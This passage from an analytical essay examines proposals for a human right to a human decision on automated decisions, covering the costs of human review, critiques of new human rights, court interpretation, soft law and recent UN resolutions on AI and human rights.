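Green concluded from the research available in 2022 that people could not reliably provide the oversight that the policies in his survey expected of them, and that the promise of oversight gave agencies false confidence in bad algorithms. He wanted agencies to publish evidence for both the algorithm and the human oversight, and to obtain public approval before using either. Solove and Matsumi doubt that machines can make moral judgments about people, but they also find that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. If they are right on both points, adding a reviewer to a bad system may leave its main problems in place.

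Reviewers can err by trusting a machine too much, but they may also distrust a good system and overturn its correct decisions. Shany and Shereshevsky describe an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in which members of the public carried out a surveillance identification task. Participants trusted highly trained humans more than highly trained AI, but preferred less-trained AI to less-trained humans. In another study, national security experts were less likely to start military action if AI had analysed the intelligence than if human analysts had. Both studies involved security tasks, so they offer only indirect evidence about welfare or lending.

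In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which takes account of due process, privacy and equality as well as accuracy. He would enforce it mainly through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because individual complaints give a distorted picture of how a system performs. He would not use machines where no measurable factor predicts what the decision-maker needs to know, or where the decision requires a moral judgment. His position is therefore closer to Shany's than it first appears, since both would leave some decisions to humans.

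Audits could have protected everyone from MiDAS, including people who never complained. But if an auditor accepts a system that is wrong in 3 per cent of cases, the people in those cases still need help. Huq can point out that no procedure eliminates mistakes, and that US due process law requires only an acceptable risk of error across all cases. But under human rights law, a person can usually complain of a violation even if the system treats most people properly. Shany's approach suits that tradition better, and a government can require both audits and appeals.

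### The costs of review

Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 300 wrong. (These figures are all invented.) Reviewers check every case and catch half of the mistakes, but they also overturn 2 per cent of the 9,700 correct decisions. They correct 150 mistakes and introduce 194 new ones, so the agency ends up with 344 mistakes instead of 300.

Now suppose that the reviewers hear only appeals. Of the 500 people who appeal, 200 have received a wrong decision. The reviewers correct 100 of those mistakes and make 6 new ones in the other 300 cases, which leaves 206 mistakes in total. The table also uses assumed times of 20 minutes for a routine check and two hours for an appeal.

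| Invented example | No review | Every case checked | Appeals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's mistakes that remain | 300 | 150 | 200 |
| New mistakes by reviewers | 0 | 194 | 6 |
| Total mistakes | 300 | 344 | 206 |
| Reviewers' time | 0 hours | 3,333 hours | 1,000 hours |

Appeals work better here because 40 per cent of appealed decisions are wrong, compared with 3 per cent of all decisions. Checking every case would reduce mistakes only if reviewers overturned fewer than about 1.5 per cent of correct decisions. On appeal, they could overturn almost a third of the correct decisions they saw and still reduce mistakes.

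They might need that margin, because Huq expects many appeals from people whose claims the software rightly refused, and he doubts that reviewers can easily tell them apart from people like Catherine Taylor. He also expects wealth, education and social class to influence who appeals. In the example, 100 mistakes never reach a reviewer. Some may be refusals of people who did not know how to appeal, and others may be wrongful payments, which the recipients have no reason to challenge.

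Counting mistakes also treats them as equally serious. A reviewer who wrongly grants a benefit wastes some public money, but one who wrongly overturns a decision to detain a dangerous defendant may enable a violent crime. In other cases, the wrongful refusal or detention is the worse mistake. An agency may therefore reasonably accept a larger number of less serious errors to prevent a smaller number of worse ones.

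The labour is also expensive. Checking every claim would occupy about two full-time employees for a year and could delay payment to thousands of people whose claims the software had decided correctly. Hearing the 500 appeals would take less than a third of that work, but one reviewer working 37.5 hours a week would still need nearly 27 weeks. Shany allows states to consider cost when they limit the right, and Huq cites the American judge Henry Friendly's observation that an additional safeguard can eventually cost more than it is worth.

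Delay is hardest on people without savings. A claimant who eventually wins may still lose her flat before a reviewer opens her file. The agency could hear urgent cases first. It could also pay benefits provisionally during an appeal, but it might then struggle to recover the money from people who lose.

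## Whether a new human right is needed, and how the proposal was received

Shany argues in the white paper that existing human rights only partly guarantee human review. If they guaranteed it fully, a new right would add little, even if the benefits of human review outweigh its drawbacks.

### What existing rights leave uncovered

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights would probably give little help to a woman whose loan application is refused by a bank's software. The covenant guarantees a fair hearing, which may require a human decision-maker in legal proceedings, but a bank can refuse a loan without any hearing. The covenant also bans inhuman or degrading treatment, which might help her if the refusal humiliated her. But this ban developed alongside the prohibition of torture, and a standard refusal letter is unlikely to qualify. Shany notes that the ban has not so far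 served as a basis for a right to deal with humans.

The ban on discrimination would help an applicant rejected by software if the software put people of her race or sex at a disadvantage. It would be less useful if she lost out because of something the law does not usually protect, such as the time of day she applied, and no use if the software treated everyone alike. Shany calls the right to an effective remedy a "secondary" right because it applies only when someone has violated another human right, so the applicant would first have to identify that other right.

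None of these guarantees lets her object simply because a machine made the decision. Shany concludes that only a new right would protect everything at stake: the quality of the decision, a fair and transparent process, and dignified treatment.

But much of this would also fall under the other rights Shany proposes, against algorithmic bias, to an explanation and to accountability. Even with all three, a machine would still have judged the applicant, and she would have no human with the power to change the result. A right to a human decision therefore fills a narrower gap than the white paper suggests. How much that gap matters depends on the dignity argument and on how many mistakes appeals correct.

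Shany could reply that a single right is easier to use, since an applicant who has to base her claim on four or five partial guarantees needs a very good lawyer. That is a fair argument for clearer law, but a statute could also make the law clearer.

### The fear of too many rights

Many human rights lawyers are wary of new rights because they fear "rights inflation", in which each right loses value as the list grows. In 1967 the philosopher Maurice Cranston made this objection to the welfare rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He thought adding false human rights would push all talk of human rights into "the twilight world of utopian aspiration".

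Shany also reports a more tactical fear, that campaigning for a new right means admitting that existing law has a gap. The new right may take decades to arrive, and in the meantime opponents may quote the campaign against a lawyer who argues that the right to a fair hearing already covers an automated decision.

Jens Theilen, in *The inflation of human rights* (2021), argues that the inflation objection is empty because it contains no test for which rights cause inflation. People can use it against whichever rights they already dislike. Cranston, for example, used it against economic and social rights, even though states had put them into a binding covenant the year before he wrote. Theilen also thinks the objection protects the status quo by making demands for social change look like threats to "real" human rights. He was writing about human rights generally, before Shany made his proposal.

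Theilen also points out that people raise the inflation objection against broad readings of old rights as well as against new rights. The objection therefore gives little support to those who would rather have courts address automated decisions under existing rights. A court that read a right to a human decision into the right to privacy would expand human rights about as much as a declaration that named the new right.

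Shany answers that human rights law has always grown when existing rights failed to protect new needs clearly and effectively. This is true, but it does not show that every unmet need deserves a human right. He is also more exposed to the objection because he proposes seven rights at once, rather than only the right to a human decision. But several of the seven mostly spell out what existing rights mean for AI, so his proposal adds fewer new rights than it seems to.

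### Whether courts could do the job

Human rights courts and UN committees often read new content into old treaties, a practice lawyers call dynamic interpretation. They have applied the right to privacy in the home to air pollution and forced evictions, and used freedom of conscience to protect people who refuse military service. Adding protection from automated decisions in the same way might seem a modest step.

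In his 2025 article on fitting digital rights into existing treaties, Shany tests whether a treaty can be read to include a digital right by looking at its wording, its drafters' intentions and the legitimate expectations of the states that joined it. Freedom of expression online easily meets these tests. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects expression through "any other media", so its drafters evidently expected new technology. He finds no comparable sign that they had decisions by AI in mind, and it is unclear whether states now expect their treaties to cover such decisions.

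Shany thinks the right to privacy, the existing right usually proposed for expansion, fits badly. A loan officer and a computer program may look at the same salary and debts, so replacing the officer does not make the decision more intrusive. It changes who decides, which has little to do with privacy.

Shany has three further objections to extending existing rights to cover automated decisions. The first is that these rights would lose coherence and become what he calls "mega-human rights". Privacy already covers police searches, reputation, reproductive choices, pollution and personal data. These protections serve such different purposes that the right as a whole gives governments little guidance, and adding automated decisions would make this worse. A court that treated the loan refusal as a privacy case might focus on how much data the bank collected and never ask whether anyone could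 review the result.

Shany also warns of political backlash if judges impose duties that states never accepted. This risk is harder to assess, because courts have rarely ruled on automated decisions on human rights grounds and he gives no example of states defying such a ruling. His last objection is about democratic legitimacy. He would rather have representative bodies than judges or experts decide which decisions the right covers and when cost can justify an exception.

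A case that Shany cites complicates his argument. In October 2023 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised informational self-determination, a person's control over data about her, as an autonomous right, while acknowledging that it partly overlaps with privacy and other existing rights. Judges can therefore recognise a separate right without creating a mega-right, although the objection about democratic legitimacy still applies.

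Shany accepts that courts could plausibly read some aspects of the right to a human decision into existing treaties. Criminal trials and detention seem the most likely places to start, because due process already applies there, while credit and recruitment would be much harder.

He also describes a paradox in the debate. The less likely a new treaty becomes, the more its potential supporters insist that the old treaties are sufficient, which makes a new one even less likely.

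### The seven rights and soft law

Shany lists seven rights for an international AI bill of human rights. The sixth combines the right to a human decision with the right to human-to-human interaction. The other six are access to AI systems, protection from uses of AI that harm privacy, freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness, transparency and explainability, freedom from manipulation by algorithms, and accountability for harm.

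The first and sixth rights could conflict. One patient may demand diagnostic software because it outperforms her doctor, while another insists on a human doctor. Letting patients choose can satisfy both, but the hospital then has to pay for both services. Shany accepts that states may introduce access to AI gradually, as their budgets allow.

Shany's shorter public version of the list, in *Is it time to reconsider our human rights*, differs slightly from the white paper. It describes the sixth right as a chance to opt out of fully automated decisions on important matters and to keep access to meaningful human oversight. The white paper allows that an appeal to a human might be enough, but the shorter version does not mention this, so its readers could reasonably expect a human decision from the start.

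Shany wants to begin with soft law partly because a new treaty seems out of reach. States concluded the last major global human rights treaty, on enforced disappearances, in 2006. International organisations, professional associations, campaign groups or universities could adopt a declaration much faster. A declaration would also postpone the dispute over whether human rights law can bind companies directly. In the 2025 article, Shany adds that a gradual approach makes sense while scientists remain uncertain how digital technology affects people and societies.

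Shany's main precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The writer H. G. Wells and others drafted a declaration of rights in 1940, when international agreement seemed remote. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, and it became the basis for two binding covenants in 1966.

A more recent precedent, the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights, is less encouraging. The principles have influenced national and European laws, but Shany calls efforts to turn them into a treaty "so far, futile". A declaration on AI could likewise change some laws without producing a binding human right.

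Relying on soft law is in some tension with Shany's criticism of the courts. Until a treaty follows, much of a declaration's legal effect would come from judges who use it to interpret existing treaties, which is the practice he wants to limit. He can answer that a declaration adopted by states shows what those states now expect, so judges who follow it are not inventing duties. This answer works well for a UN General Assembly declaration but much less well for a text by academics or campaigners, which represents no state's expectations and has no better democratic credentials than a court.

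### How experts responded

Shany tested his ideas in four expert consultations, which his Oxford programme organised with human rights centres at Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria. Participants broadly agreed that human rights standards specific to AI would be useful. Most also accepted in principle that new and more detailed norms could supplement existing rights.

Opinions differed on whether a new bill of rights was necessary. Some preferred to build gradually on existing law through court rulings, academic case studies and separate rules for different sectors. Shany attributes the disagreement partly to different views about letting judges and experts develop the law, and partly to doubts about achieving anything new in a political climate that favours national security and is hostile to regulation.

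Participants broadly agreed that states were unlikely to conclude a global treaty, and that any they did conclude would probably be heavily diluted. They were only slightly more hopeful about adding AI protocols to regional human rights treaties. Many considered a soft-law text the most realistic first step and would leave the question of who should enforce the rights until later.

These findings come from Shany's own account, which gives no numbers. The meetings took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot identify the critics and read their arguments. The account also covers the bill of rights as a whole and does not record what participants thought of the right to a human decision. People who attend events at human rights centres are probably more sympathetic to new rights than most governments are.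 If they were divided over the need for a new bill, states will probably be harder to persuade.

Few published replies to Shany appear to address this particular right. Huq's objection is the most developed argument against a right to a human decision, but it dates from 2020, three years before Shany posted his paper. The small number of replies is not evidence that other scholars agree with him, since the 2023 paper appeared as a draft and the white paper is only a year old.

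### The wider debate at the UN

Others have called for international human rights law to address AI. Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, argued for a comprehensive framework under international law nine months before Shany's white paper appeared. Supporters presented their text in Geneva at a side event of the UN Human Rights Council.

On 6 October 2026 the council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI and human rights. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored it. It passed without a vote, so no state opposed it strongly enough to force one, though some may have been unenthusiastic.

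Shany reports in *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, published by the Institute for Ethics in AI, that the preamble calls for "meaningful human oversight", along with transparency, accountability and effective remedies. According to GPD (2023), an advocacy organisation, the council's earlier resolution on new technologies, from 2023, also contained recommendations on human oversight of AI.

Oversight differs from an individual right, because a government could appoint a team to supervise its welfare software without giving any claimant a human decision or an appeal. Shany's account of the preamble lists the rights that AI may endanger, including privacy, non-discrimination, free expression and participation in public affairs, but the list does not include the right to a human decision.

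Shany calls the resolution "a welcome development" but thinks it "falls short in several ways". By the white paper's standards, one weakness is that the resolution leaves too much to governments. It asks them to consider human rights when they regulate AI and to take "appropriate measures" against harm, while allowing for national contexts and capacities. The white paper criticises the Council of Europe's AI convention for similarly open-ended wording.

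The UN's human rights office went further in a 2026 report, summarised in CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. The report recommends meaningful human oversight and a right to challenge decisions made with AI assistance. It also recommends public registers of the AI systems that governments use, which could help people discover decisions they could challenge. Where states cannot effectively reduce serious risks, the office says they should refrain from using certain systems or ban them.

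The right to challenge is wider than Shany's proposed right in that it covers AI-assisted decisions even when a human was involved. It could also be weaker, depending on who hears the challenge. If a government could have a second AI system review the first one's decision, the claimant could appeal without ever getting a decision from a human.
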